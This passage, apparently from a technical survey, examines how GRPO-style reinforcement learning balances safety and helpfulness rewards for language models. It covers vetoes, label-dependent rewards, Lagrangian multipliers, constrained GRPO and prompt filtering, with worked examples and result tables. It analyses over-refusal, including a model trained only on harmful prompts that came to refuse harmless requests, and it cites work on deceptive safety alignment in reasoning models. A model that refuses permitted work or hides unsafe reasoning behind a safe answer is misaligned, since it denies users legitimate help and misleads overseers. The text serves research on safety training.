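Since −16 is below −5, every violating conversation ranks below every clean one, no matter how good the care was otherwise. This guarantee depends on the ranks being bounded. Ordinary standardized scores can reach −3 each in a group of ten, so five of them could add up to −15. A developer with more scores or larger groups would have to raise λ.

Because the veto comes after normalization, a large penalty doesn't compress the differences among the clean conversations. The veto also works when every conversation in the group contains a violation. Gated rewards would tie in that case, but the veto gives all ten conversations −16, which makes them less likely. The group still contains no example of what the model should do instead, so the update can move probability from one unsafe response to another.

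If only the helpfulness ranks were used, the wallet responses would get advantages of −1, +0.33, −16 and −16. The bare refusal (A) again has a negative advantage, because the ranking includes the unsafe answers and A is the least helpful of the four. Training would push the unsafe answers down 16 times as hard, so the refusal may well become more likely overall. Still, a developer who wants to reinforce bare refusals would have to give them some credit in the performance score.

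Song and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with each method and tested it on 200 new scenarios, with ten conversations per scenario:

| Method | Conversations with a violation | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Ranks and turn-by-turn scores, no veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| Full T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

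The veto accounts for nearly all of the safety gain. Adding it to GDPO cut violations by almost two-thirds and lowered quality by 0.02. Adding it to the version with ranks and turn-by-turn scores cut violations by more than two-thirds without measurably lowering quality.

It is less clear whether the penalty had to be a veto. The GDPO baseline treated safety as one of five equally weighted scores, so good results on the others could outweigh a violation, as Song and colleagues point out. A much larger safety weight would have made that rarer. The experiment compares an overriding penalty with a weak one but does not test the obvious alternative, a large but finite safety weight. Refusing is also seldom an option in conversations with a dementia patient, unlike with single harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a veto of this size would cause over-refusal.

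## Using different rewards for harmful and benign prompts

Products, gates and vetoes all need a rule for combining two scores on the same response. A developer can avoid needing one by scoring responses to harmful prompts for safety alone and responses to benign prompts for helpfulness alone:

- r = s if the prompt is harmful
- r = h if the prompt is benign

GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so scoring harmful prompts for safety and benign prompts for helpfulness avoids trading one off against the other within a group. This method has no penalty or score weight to tune, but every training prompt must be labeled harmful or benign.

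On the wallet prompt, the safety scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Training suppresses both unsafe answers, but it doesn't favor B's useful advice over A's bare refusal. Because A and B have equal advantages, training more often reinforces whichever kind of refusal the model already produces more often. Once all four responses are safe, their advantages are all zero and GRPO stops improving the refusals.

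On a benign prompt, a refusal gets a reward of 0. If two answers to "How do I kill a Python process?" score 0.9 and 0.7 for helpfulness and two refusals score 0, the answers get advantages of +1.23 and +0.74, and each refusal gets −0.98.

### How the prompt mix sets the balance

Safety and helpfulness still affect each other because the same model answers both kinds of prompt, and training on one kind can change its behavior on the other. The balance between them now depends largely on how many groups of harmful and benign prompts contribute to each update.

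Doubling the safety reward makes safety count for more under Dr. GRPO but not under GRPO. To give safety more weight under GRPO, a developer has to add harmful prompts or scale up the advantages on those prompts after normalization.

Harmful prompts' share of the update can also differ greatly from their share of the training set. Pass-or-fail safety scores often tie, while scores from a reward model that grades helpfulness in decimals almost never do. The next table assumes that half the prompts are harmful, that each group has eight responses, that every harmful prompt has the same rate of safe responses, and that no benign group ties.

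| Safe rate on harmful prompts | Harmful groups that are mixed | Harmful share of all groups with a signal | Harmful share of prompts needed for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 36% | 64% |
| 95% | 33.7% | 25% | 75% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 7% | 93% |

So a training set that is half harmful becomes, in effect, mostly a helpfulness training set as the model gets safer. This imbalance partly corrects itself. If the benign prompts make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, unsafe answers reappear, more harmful groups become mixed, and the safety signal returns. It returns only after the model has become less safe, however, and only on the kinds of harmful request that the training set contains. (Filtering out tied groups changes the mix again.)

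### Harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts

Kim and colleagues use this design in TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a method for training a model to reason before it answers. On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier rates the final answer for several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. On harmless prompts, a general preference reward model called GRM scores how well the answer does the task, and a sigmoid maps the score to between 0 and 1.

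The researchers chose the 0.1 cutoff to give the model more freedom to explore. The cutoff also gives harmless refusals the same reward when their harm ratings differ only slightly. For example, ratings of 0.01 and 0.04 both earn a reward of 1.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 prompts after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. The harmful prompts came from two public datasets and from attacks they generated against the fine-tuned model. These attacks target the model's weak points, so they should produce more unsafe responses to learn from than requests the model already refuses reliably. The harmless prompts combined ordinary instructions with what the paper calls ambiguous prompts, harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones.

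The team trained models on prompt sets that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks on HarmBench, but they also refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts and reasoned more briefly. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, a preference-based method, barely became safer with more harmful prompts, so changing the mix seems to be a much more effective way to control safety in reinforcement learning. The total stayed at 2,000 prompts, so each extra harmful prompt replaced a harmless one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding safety training from the effect of removing helpfulness training.

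The extreme case is training on harmful prompts alone, as in the run described earlier, which ended with the model refusing harmless requests. Such a model doesn't recover, because once it refuses everything, all responses in each group get the same reward, and the training set has no prompts where refusing earns a lower reward.

Ambiguous prompts matter because GRPO can only discourage refusals that the model produces. The model rarely refuses a request to summarize an article, so a group for that prompt usually contains no refusal to discourage. A harmless request that sounds alarming produces both refusals and answers. In the TARS experiments, adding these ambiguous prompts reduced refusals and maintained safety, including in the models trained with 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts.

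The mixed training also preserved some variation in how much the model reasons. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model trained on an even mix averaged 290 tokens of reasoning for hate speech and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. A model that had learned one stock refusal would probably show less difference.

The case for splitting the reward is weaker. Kim and colleagues also tried using GRM to score responses to harmful prompts, so one preference model supplied every reward. This design and separate rewards achieved similar combinations of safety and compliance. Separate rewards covered a wider range, including safer models that refused more, so their main advantage was control over the balance. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) also used one reward model for all prompts, but with a different training algorithm.

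### Training without harmful prompts

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite extreme, GRPO with no harmful prompts. They mainly studied an extra training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which a model learns from documents and reasoning traces about both safety and general tasks. They then ran GRPO on models with and without this stage, using either a balanced set of 5,000 safety and general prompts or 5,000 general prompts only.

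A judge graded responses to general prompts on task performance alone and responses to safety prompts on both safety and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. Including helpfulness in the safety grade addresses the tie between A and B, because a refusal with useful advice can score higher than one without it.

Without the extra stage, Qwen3-4B's final safety score was 13.2 points lower after general-only GRPO than after balanced GRPO. With the extra stage, the difference was only 1.4 points. In both cases, replacing half of the general prompts with safety prompts hardly changed performance on general tasks. The pattern was the same for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

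These differences show that the value of harmful prompts depends on the starting model. A model that has already learned to handle harmful requests needs fewer of them in reinforcement learning, at least over a run of this length. Because the differences are between the end points of two training runs, they don't show that general-only GRPO made a model less safe than it was before.

The paper also varied the share of unsafe prompts in the extra stage, which trains the model to predict text and uses no rewards. With only unsafe prompts, successful attacks fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance dropped. A share of 25% gave the best overall balance. This result can't be used to choose the share for GRPO, because the number of useful groups can differ greatly from the number of prompts.

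### Mislabelled and dual-use prompts

When the label selects the reward, a wrong label selects the wrong reward. The two possible errors have very different consequences.

If a harmless question is mislabeled as harmful, a pass-or-fail safety reward gives 1 to both refusals and safe answers. The responses in the group then all get the same reward, so the prompt is wasted but does no other harm. Decimal scores can do more damage, because if refusals score even slightly higher on safety than helpful answers, GRPO can amplify the difference and train the model to refuse.

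If a harmful request is labelled benign, a helpfulness reward can train the model to fulfil it. On the wallet prompt, the theft instructions have the highest helpfulness score, so training favors them most. Mislabelling is just as serious when the model is already fairly safe. If seven responses are refusals with a score of 0 and one contains the instructions, that one response gets an advantage of +2.65. GRPO reinforces this rare lapse through the same mechanism that would correct it if the prompt were labelled correctly. A helpfulness judge that gives harmful instructions no credit would prevent this.

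Rewarding refusal directly makes labels matter even more. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, gives the defender one reward for safe content and another for refusing exactly when the prompt is unsafe. Suppose each is worth +1 or −1 and a developer adds them:

| Response | Prompt labelled harmful | Prompt labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | +2 | 0 |
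| Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | +2 |
| Unsafe answer | −2 | 0 |

With correct labels, this reward explicitly discourages over-refusal. But mislabeling a harmless question as harmful trains the model to refuse it, where a pass-or-fail safety reward would have produced a tie. Mislabeling a harmful request as benign gives refusals and unsafe answers the same reward, so training no longer favors refusing over complying. Even with the right label, if the classifier treats B as a safe answer rather than a refusal, B gets 0 and the bare refusal gets 2.

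Checking the labels by hand doesn't settle every case, because some requests are dual-use. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or someone planning harm. These prompts need both scores, because a safety-only reward doesn't measure whether the parent gets useful advice, and a helpfulness-only reward doesn't measure whether the answer contains a recipe for poison gas. A developer can combine the scores with a product or a gate and use the separate rewards only for prompts with clear labels. The ambiguous prompts in TARS don't test this case, because the dataset's creators intended all of them to be harmless.

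### A benign reward that still includes safety

Chen and colleagues use a less complete separation, which they call a category-aware reward. A reward model scores each response for safety, utility and honesty, taking both the reasoning and the final answer into account. With m as the mean of the three scores, the reward is

- s on a harmful prompt
- min(s, m) on a benign prompt

Responses in the wrong format get 0 on either kind of prompt.

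On a benign prompt, the mean raises the reward for useful responses, and the minimum caps each response's reward at its safety score. The cap protects against the worse labelling error, which is labelling a harmful prompt as benign. If the wallet prompt is labelled benign and all four responses have an honesty score of 1, the rewards for A to D are 0.67, 0.87, 0 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.73, +1.24, −0.98 and −0.98. Training therefore makes the theft instructions less likely despite the wrong label.

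In this example, the benign reward works better than the safety-only reward that the method uses on harmful prompts, because it ranks B above A. It also avoids the product reward's weakness when a judge gives every unsafe answer the same low safety score, such as 0.1. The minimum is then 0.1 for every unsafe answer whose mean is at least 0.1, so these answers tie.

The disadvantage is that refusals of harmless questions keep much of their reward. A refusal with scores of 1 for safety, 0 for utility and 0.8 for honesty earns 0.60. A weak but honest attempt with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 earns 0.57, so training favors the refusal. With a reward based on utility alone, the attempt would earn 0.3 and the refusal 0.

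Chen and colleagues counter this with a second component. On benign prompts only, they add a KL term that pulls the model toward its behavior before safety training. This term has an effect even when every response in a group gets the same reward, and limiting it to benign prompts avoids restoring unsafe answers to harmful ones. The approach requires a starting model that seldom refuses harmless requests, because the KL term would also preserve over-refusal. Qwen3-8B met this condition, with a refusal rate of 0.4% on XSTest before safety training.

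The name "benign-only" is slightly misleading, because the method keeps the ordinary KL term on all prompts. The benign-only term and the ordinary term each have a coefficient of 1.0, so if both use the same original model as the reference, the total KL coefficient is 2.0 on benign prompts and 1.0 on harmful prompts.

The researchers tested the two components on Qwen3-8B. All four runs below also included the method's other parts, which filter responses and train the model on written examples of safe responses.

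| Category-aware reward | Extra KL term on benign prompts | XSTest refusals | Average safety error | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% | 2.36% | 78.89% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% | 2.04% | 79.96% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% | 2.25% | 79.94% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 1.88% | 80.64% |

The KL term and the reward each roughly halved the refusals when used alone, lowering the rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Together they removed nearly all refusals, lowering the rate by 13.2 points. This is close to the sum of the separate reductions, which suggests that the two components mostly prevented different refusals.

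One figure in the first row must be wrong or calculated differently. In the paper's main results, the average safety error includes XSTest refusals as one of four rates, so a refusal rate of 14.4% would make the average at least 3.6%, not the 2.36% reported. The improvement in refusals may well be real, but its starting point is uncertain.

The comparison with plain GRPO matters more to a developer who wants to use only these two components. Plain GRPO refused 2.0% of the XSTest prompts on the same model, so most of the over-refusal in the first row came from the method's other parts, and the new reward and KL term corrected it. The difference between 2.0% and 1.2% is two prompts out of 250. The gap is larger on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where plain GRPO refused 25.6% and the full method refused 0.4%. But the paper includes no run that adds only the category-aware reward and the benign KL term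 to plain GRPO, so their separate contribution on that model is unknown.

### Different rewards for the reasoning and the answer

Kim and Kumar also score harmful and harmless prompts differently, but they give opposite rewards to the reasoning and the final answer of the same response. The model earns reward for exploring in its reasoning how it could produce an unsafe response, and then for giving a safe final answer, so a single model learns both roles.

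They argue that a model's reasoning about safety often only approves a decision the model has already made. Working out what a harmful answer would involve should help the model tell an actual threat from a question that only sounds like one. In their experiments, this training reduced over-refusal and helped the model withstand attacks that insert harmful content into its reasoning. The second result is plausible because the model was trained to return to a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

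A single reward for the whole response would work poorly for this purpose. Suppose unsafe reasoning gets 1 point and a safe answer gets another. A response with unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer then gets 1 point, the same as one with safe reasoning and a safe answer. Standard GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't reward the reasoning and penalize the answer in the same response. Kim and Kumar found that rewards for intermediate steps were crucial for stable training.

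*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of what the reasoning should contain. Its reward is

R = ½ · (safety of the reasoning × early recognition of harm) + ½ · safety of the answer

The paper compared this reward with each of its three components alone, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The full reward was best at getting the model to recognize harm in its reasoning and to keep that reasoning consistent with its final answer, but the final answers were somewhat less safe than when only answer safety was rewarded. Rewarding one part of a response can therefore weaken the incentive to make the other safe, even when both are supposed to be safe.

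The choice between these approaches depends partly on who can read the reasoning. If users can see it, or if a developer later trains another model on it, a detailed plan for a harmful act does damage even when the model then refuses. Kim and Kumar's method suits systems that keep the reasoning private, but a leak would still expose material that the training deliberately encouraged.

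## Treating safety as a constraint with a learned multiplier

In constrained optimization, the developer caps the rate of unsafe responses, for example at 2% of responses to harmful prompts, and training adjusts the weight on safety until the model meets the cap. The developer doesn't have to guess which setting will give an acceptable rate, as they do when choosing weights, penalties or prompt mixes themselves.

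Let c be 1 if the judge finds a response unsafe and 0 if not, so that c = 1 − s for a pass-or-fail safety score. With d as the cap, the problem is

maximize the average of h, subject to (average of c) ≤ d

The standard approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

(average of h) − λ·(average of c − d)

The optimizer updates the model to increase this expression. Between updates, a second rule raises λ when the violation rate is above the cap and lowers λ when the rate is below the cap, though never below zero.

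### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made this the standard formulation for language models, a few months after *BeaverTails* (2023) used a similar multiplier. For *Safe RLHF*, annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, then maximized reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

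Safe RLHF uses PPO, which estimates advantages with a learned value model. Its objective divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ/(1 + λ). It doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group, so a change in λ changes the balance directly.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also used new preference data, and later rounds added new attack prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. A narrower comparison in the first round tested the multiplier against seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favored safety too much. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

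### One training step under GRPO

The simplest way to bring the multiplier into GRPO is to put the penalty in the reward:

1. The model samples a group of responses to each prompt, and judges give each response h and c.
2. Each response gets the reward r = h − λ(c − d). GRPO normalizes these rewards within the group and updates the model.
3. The trainer measures the violation rate v on the batch and sets λ to λ + η(v − d), or to zero if that is negative. η sets the step size.

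Suppose the cap d on the violation rate is 0.02, the step size η is 0.5 and the multiplier λ is 1. If 4 of 32 responses to harmful prompts are unsafe, the violation rate v is 0.125 and λ rises to 1.05. With only 32 responses, v can only be 0%, 3.1%, 6.3% and so on, which is too coarse for a 2% cap. Dai and colleagues therefore use a moving average over batches.

The cap has no direct effect on the model update. Subtracting the group mean from a reward gives

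r_i − μ = (h_i − μ_h) − λ(c_i − μ_c)

and d has dropped out. A cap of 1% and a cap of 20% produce identical updates as long as λ is the same. The cap matters only in step 3, through its effect on future values of λ.

As with any weighted sum, a larger safety weight has no effect in groups where every response is unsafe, but all of those responses still count toward the violation rate. If half of all groups are entirely unsafe, as Chen and colleagues found under plain GRPO, the rate is at least 50% and λ keeps rising, whatever the model does on the other prompts. In mixed groups, the high λ then leaves the model little incentive to prefer a useful refusal like B to a bare one.

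### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies where in this procedure the multiplier should enter. Its method, Constrained GRPO, uses violation indicators like c as costs, so a threshold of 0.01 means a violation rate of 1%. It also passes one adjustable number for the main reward and one for each constraint through a softmax, so that their weights sum to 1. A constraint can then account for nearly the whole update without making the updates ever larger.

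Like GDPO, the method standardizes each score before weighting it. With a single safety constraint of weight w, the advantage is

A = (1 − w)·z_h − w·z_c

where z_c is the standardized violation.

Their main theorem shows how the update responds when one weight changes. If the scores are combined before normalization, raising one weight lowers the share of the others, because the total is fixed, and also changes the standard deviation used to normalize the combined score. This second effect depends on how the scores vary together in that group. Standardizing each score before combining them removes the second effect but not the first. Girgis and colleagues conclude that when the scores are combined first, changing one multiplier alters the relative weight of the reward and all the other constraints.

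The wallet prompt shows the effect of the shared standard deviation. The next table uses the simpler reward h − λc and lists the weight of each standardized score after GRPO normalizes the total.

| Multiplier λ | Weight on safety | Weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.07 |

Raising the multiplier tenfold doesn't strengthen the push toward safety at all. It slightly weakens it, and nearly eliminates the push toward helpfulness.

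Dividing by a shared standard deviation can't change the balance between safety and helpfulness within a single group, so the distortion arises only when the optimizer adds up groups. A higher λ shrinks the helpfulness signal in groups where safety scores vary, but helpfulness keeps its full weight of 1 in groups where all safety scores are equal. These include groups in which every response is unsafe, so a rising multiplier concentrates helpfulness training partly on the prompts where it does the most harm.

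Constrained GRPO reduces this problem. When every response in a group is unsafe, the safety term z_c is zero and the advantage is (1 − w)·z_h, where w is the safety weight and z_h is the helpfulness term. A safety weight near 1 therefore makes the push toward detailed instructions very small, but it also shrinks helpfulness training on benign prompts by the same factor. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that one constraint the model can't meet may stall progress on the others.

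### Why a multiplier is not a priority

On the wallet prompt, Constrained GRPO ranks the bare refusal A above the theft instructions C only if safety counts more than 1.39 times as much as helpfulness, which means a safety weight above 0.58 when the weights sum to 1. A safety weight of 0.55 therefore still ranks C above A, even though it is larger than the helpfulness weight. If the scores are combined before normalization, the threshold for the safety weight is 0.5.

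The threshold also varies between groups because separate normalization rescales each group's scores. It can reach 0.67 in groups of eight with pass-or-fail safety scores.

A learned multiplier also depends on how hard the cap is to meet. If the model is already under the cap, the multiplier can fall to zero even when the developer cares about safety more than anything else.

### Results in a gridworld, driving and mathematics

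Girgis and colleagues first tested the two orders of combination in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The cap on each violation rate was 1%. Combining before normalization drove both rates almost to zero early on, although the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose toward the caps and training varied less across five random seeds.

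In another test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits when the scores were combined first. This fits Wang's experiment, where a small coefficient cancelled out whenever the main reward was tied.

The driving experiment used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. Its score multiplies four pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, by an average of softer measures, such as progress along the route. One failed check makes the score zero. Stage 1 of the benchmark tests driving in real scenes, and stage 2 tests recovery from bad positions in synthetic ones. Training started from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model already fine-tuned on driving. One setup used the benchmark score as the reward, while the other maximized the softer measures and required a 99% pass rate on three of the checks.

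| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 1 drivable-area pass rate | Stage 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.444 |
| GRPO, multiplicative reward | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.381 |
| GRPO with multipliers, combined before normalization | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.436 |
| GRPO with multipliers, combined after normalization | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.516 |
| PPO, multiplicative reward | 0.589 | 73.1% | 0.415 |
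| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.536 |

Training directly on the multiplicative score lowered that score under both GRPO and PPO. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever a check fails. That may not be the whole explanation for GRPO, because most trajectories passed the checks from the start. The GRPO model made more progress along the route (0.944, up from 0.836) but avoided at-fault collisions less often (89.7%, down from 95.3%). In groups where every trajectory passes, normalization enlarges small differences in the softer measures, which could have taught the model to drive faster at the expense of safety.

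Learned multipliers did much better. Combining after normalization gave the best stage 1 score, but PPO-Lagrangian had a small lead in stage 2. PPO-Lagrangian applies a multiplier in PPO with a learned value model, which is a second 3-billion-parameter network, so its small advantage requires considerably more computation. No method reached the 99% target for staying on the drivable area. The stage 1 set has only 450 scenes, and the paper reports one score per method without a spread across seeds, so the gap between 0.743 and 0.774 is less certain than the gap between either score and 0.612.

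The training curves show why the order matters. With the scores combined first, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below target and progress kept increasing. Ties probably explain this too, since progress keeps its full influence in scenes where all 16 trajectories pass or all fail the check.

For mathematics, Girgis and colleagues made short reasoning the main reward and treated correctness and two format rules as constraints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

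| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Multipliers, combined before normalization | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Multipliers, combined after normalization | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Required accuracy in training | 75% | 90% | 95% |

PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate on the 7B model, but its answers were longer, at 328 tokens against 257. GDPO's answers were only 127 tokens, but it was less accurate, partly because it had no accuracy requirement.

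All models trained with constraints met the required accuracy on the training problems, but none did on the test set. Constrained GRPO fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points. A model that meets a 2% cap on unsafe responses in training could similarly exceed it on new prompts.

None of these experiments tests safety against helpfulness in dialogue. In other work, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots with separately normalized rewards and costs, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to images but keeps learned advantage estimates instead of using GRPO's group comparison.

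### Caps on harm and over-refusal

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) is the closest test. It trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images and text. It set a 10% cap on harmful assistance for harmful prompts and another 10% cap on refusals for benign prompts, each with its own multiplier. A scorer used the text of each response to estimate the probabilities that it was harmful, a refusal or useful.

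Han scores harmful prompts for harm alone and benign prompts for usefulness and willingness to answer. If p is the probability of harm, the reward on a harmful prompt is (1 − p) − λp, or 1 − (1 + λ)p. The multiplier λ only scales the differences between rewards, so plain GRPO cancels it when it standardizes them. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a safety reward that is just the weighted violation, so its multiplier would also cancel if there were only one constraint and GRPO standardized the reward in the usual way.

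A second problem was that the scorer overestimated refusals. Its average refusal probability on benign training responses was 0.18, while a judge found that only 2% were refusals. With an error of +0.16, meeting a 10% cap would require a true refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, although it hardly refused anything. Han corrected this by labeling 200 responses per question and fitting a curve that converts the scorer's probabilities to realistic rates. The base reward still used the raw scores, because the curve maps some different scores to the same value, which would have created ties.

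The table gives the share of harmful responses on about 1,000 new adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs.

| How the advantages are computed | No caps | Caps, raw scores | Caps, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, then normalized (plain GRPO) | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Each part normalized first (Constrained GRPO) | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division by the standard deviation (as in Dr. GRPO) | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

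Under plain GRPO, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. The correction makes the cancellation inexact, but evidently not enough to help. Constrained GRPO with corrected scores produced less harm than plain GRPO in every run. Refusals of the 100 held-out benign prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, an increase of fewer than three prompts. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the benign prompts.

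Han deliberately distorted the scores from Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities, without changing their order. Inflating the scores raised both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Deflating them returned the harm multiplier to zero and left the model about as harmful as one trained without a cap. GRPO's group comparison only requires scores that rank responses correctly, but a cap also requires the average score to match the actual rate.

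Another experiment tested whether a learned multiplier can be reused as a fixed weight in later training. In one run with Jev and a 10% cap on harm, the harm multiplier peaked at 2 and settled at 1.42, and the harm rate was 7.6%. Fixing the weight at 2 gave a harm rate of 8.1%, but fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, almost the same as without a cap. This suggests that the final value is lower than the weight needed earlier in training. The evidence is weak, though, because three runs with the same cap gave harm rates of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%.

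These are the most relevant results for safety training, but they come from one small model answering single requests. Responses to harmful prompts received no helpfulness reward, so the results don't show how the multiplier handles a conflict like the one between A and C. The 10% cap is also loose. With a 5% cap, the estimated rate was still 9% at the end of the standard 80-step run.

### An average is not a guarantee

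Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint to apply to every response to every prompt. They then replaced it with a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning can't readily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

A cap on the average violation rate can allow serious failures. Suppose the cap is 1% across 1,000 harmful prompts. A model meets it if it gives an unsafe answer to each prompt 1% of the time, but also if it answers ten prompts unsafely every time and the rest safely. Including benign prompts in the average makes the cap looser. If half the prompts are benign and never produce violations, an overall rate of 1% means 2% on the harmful ones.

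When costs are on a continuous scale, as in Safe RLHF, very safe responses can also offset a dangerous one. Three responses with costs of −2 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero. Violation indicators prevent this, because no response can count as less than zero violations.

Training can also make a model less safe if its violation rate starts below the cap. For example, if the rate starts at 0.5% and the cap is 2%, the multiplier falls to zero and helpfulness alone determines the reward. The violation rate can then rise to 2%, much as the rates in the gridworld rose to their caps. A developer can limit this by keeping the multiplier above a minimum, such as 1. With pass-or-fail safety scores, a weighted sum ranks refusals ahead of unsafe answers once the safety weight exceeds 1.

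Some later methods strengthen the constraint itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and adds a statistical test that guarantees this with a chosen probability. The test accounts for uncertainty in the measured average, but individual responses can still be unsafe.

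A developer can also combine a multiplier with a penalty applied to each violating response after normalization. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* for a hybrid vehicle that had to end each trip with its battery near a target charge. Their method sustained an average success rate of 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, though many trips still missed the target. The method performed worse when either the multiplier or the individual penalties were removed.

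## Filtering prompts and responses by pass rate

A multiplier changes how much safety counts, but it cannot create a safety signal in a group where every response has the same safety score. Developers can instead change which prompts or responses enter the update. Most such filters were developed for mathematics, where dropping a problem that the model always solves does little harm. In safety training, the same filters can drop requests that the model always answers unsafely, as well as requests that it reliably refuses now but may not refuse later.

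### Filtering before training

Offline filtering takes place once, before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The starting model answers each candidate prompt several times, for example eight.
2. A judge decides which responses pass. The share that pass is the estimated pass rate.
3. The developer keeps the prompts whose estimates fall in a middle band, such as 10% to 90%, and trains only on those.

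With eight responses per prompt, this band keeps every prompt with one to seven passes.

Eight responses give a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If the model answers a harmful prompt safely 90% of the time, all eight responses will be safe in 43% of trials, so the filter would drop nearly half of such prompts. GRPO could have used them, because their groups would contain both safe and unsafe responses on 57% of visits. Even a prompt that the model answers safely 69% of the time produces eight safe responses about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a developer would need 299 safe responses in a row.

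Pass rates also change as the model learns. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to call software tools and found that only around 20% of prompts gave GRPO a learning signal. In one of the two experiments, they had already removed very easy and very hard prompts from the training set. Because prompts moved between useful and useless during training, the researchers consider it unreliable to filter only once, before training.

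### Dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling filters during training instead. It comes from *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the model generates G responses to each.
2. The trainer scores the responses and discards every group in which all are correct or all are wrong.
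3. It adds the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, it draws more prompts and repeats the first two steps.
4. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

The batch therefore always contains the same number of mixed groups, however many ties the model produces. In *DAPO*, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes to GRPO. *DAPO* added the changes one at a time, with dynamic sampling last, so the gain might have been different without the earlier changes.

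A later paper, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only worse ones to compare. That can't happen under DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the cause is unclear.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects to dynamic sampling on theoretical grounds. On hard prompts, the method multiplies the expected advantage of wrong responses by a factor that grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero, while the factor for correct responses stays close to 1. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong responses it sampled instead of strengthening the rare correct ones.

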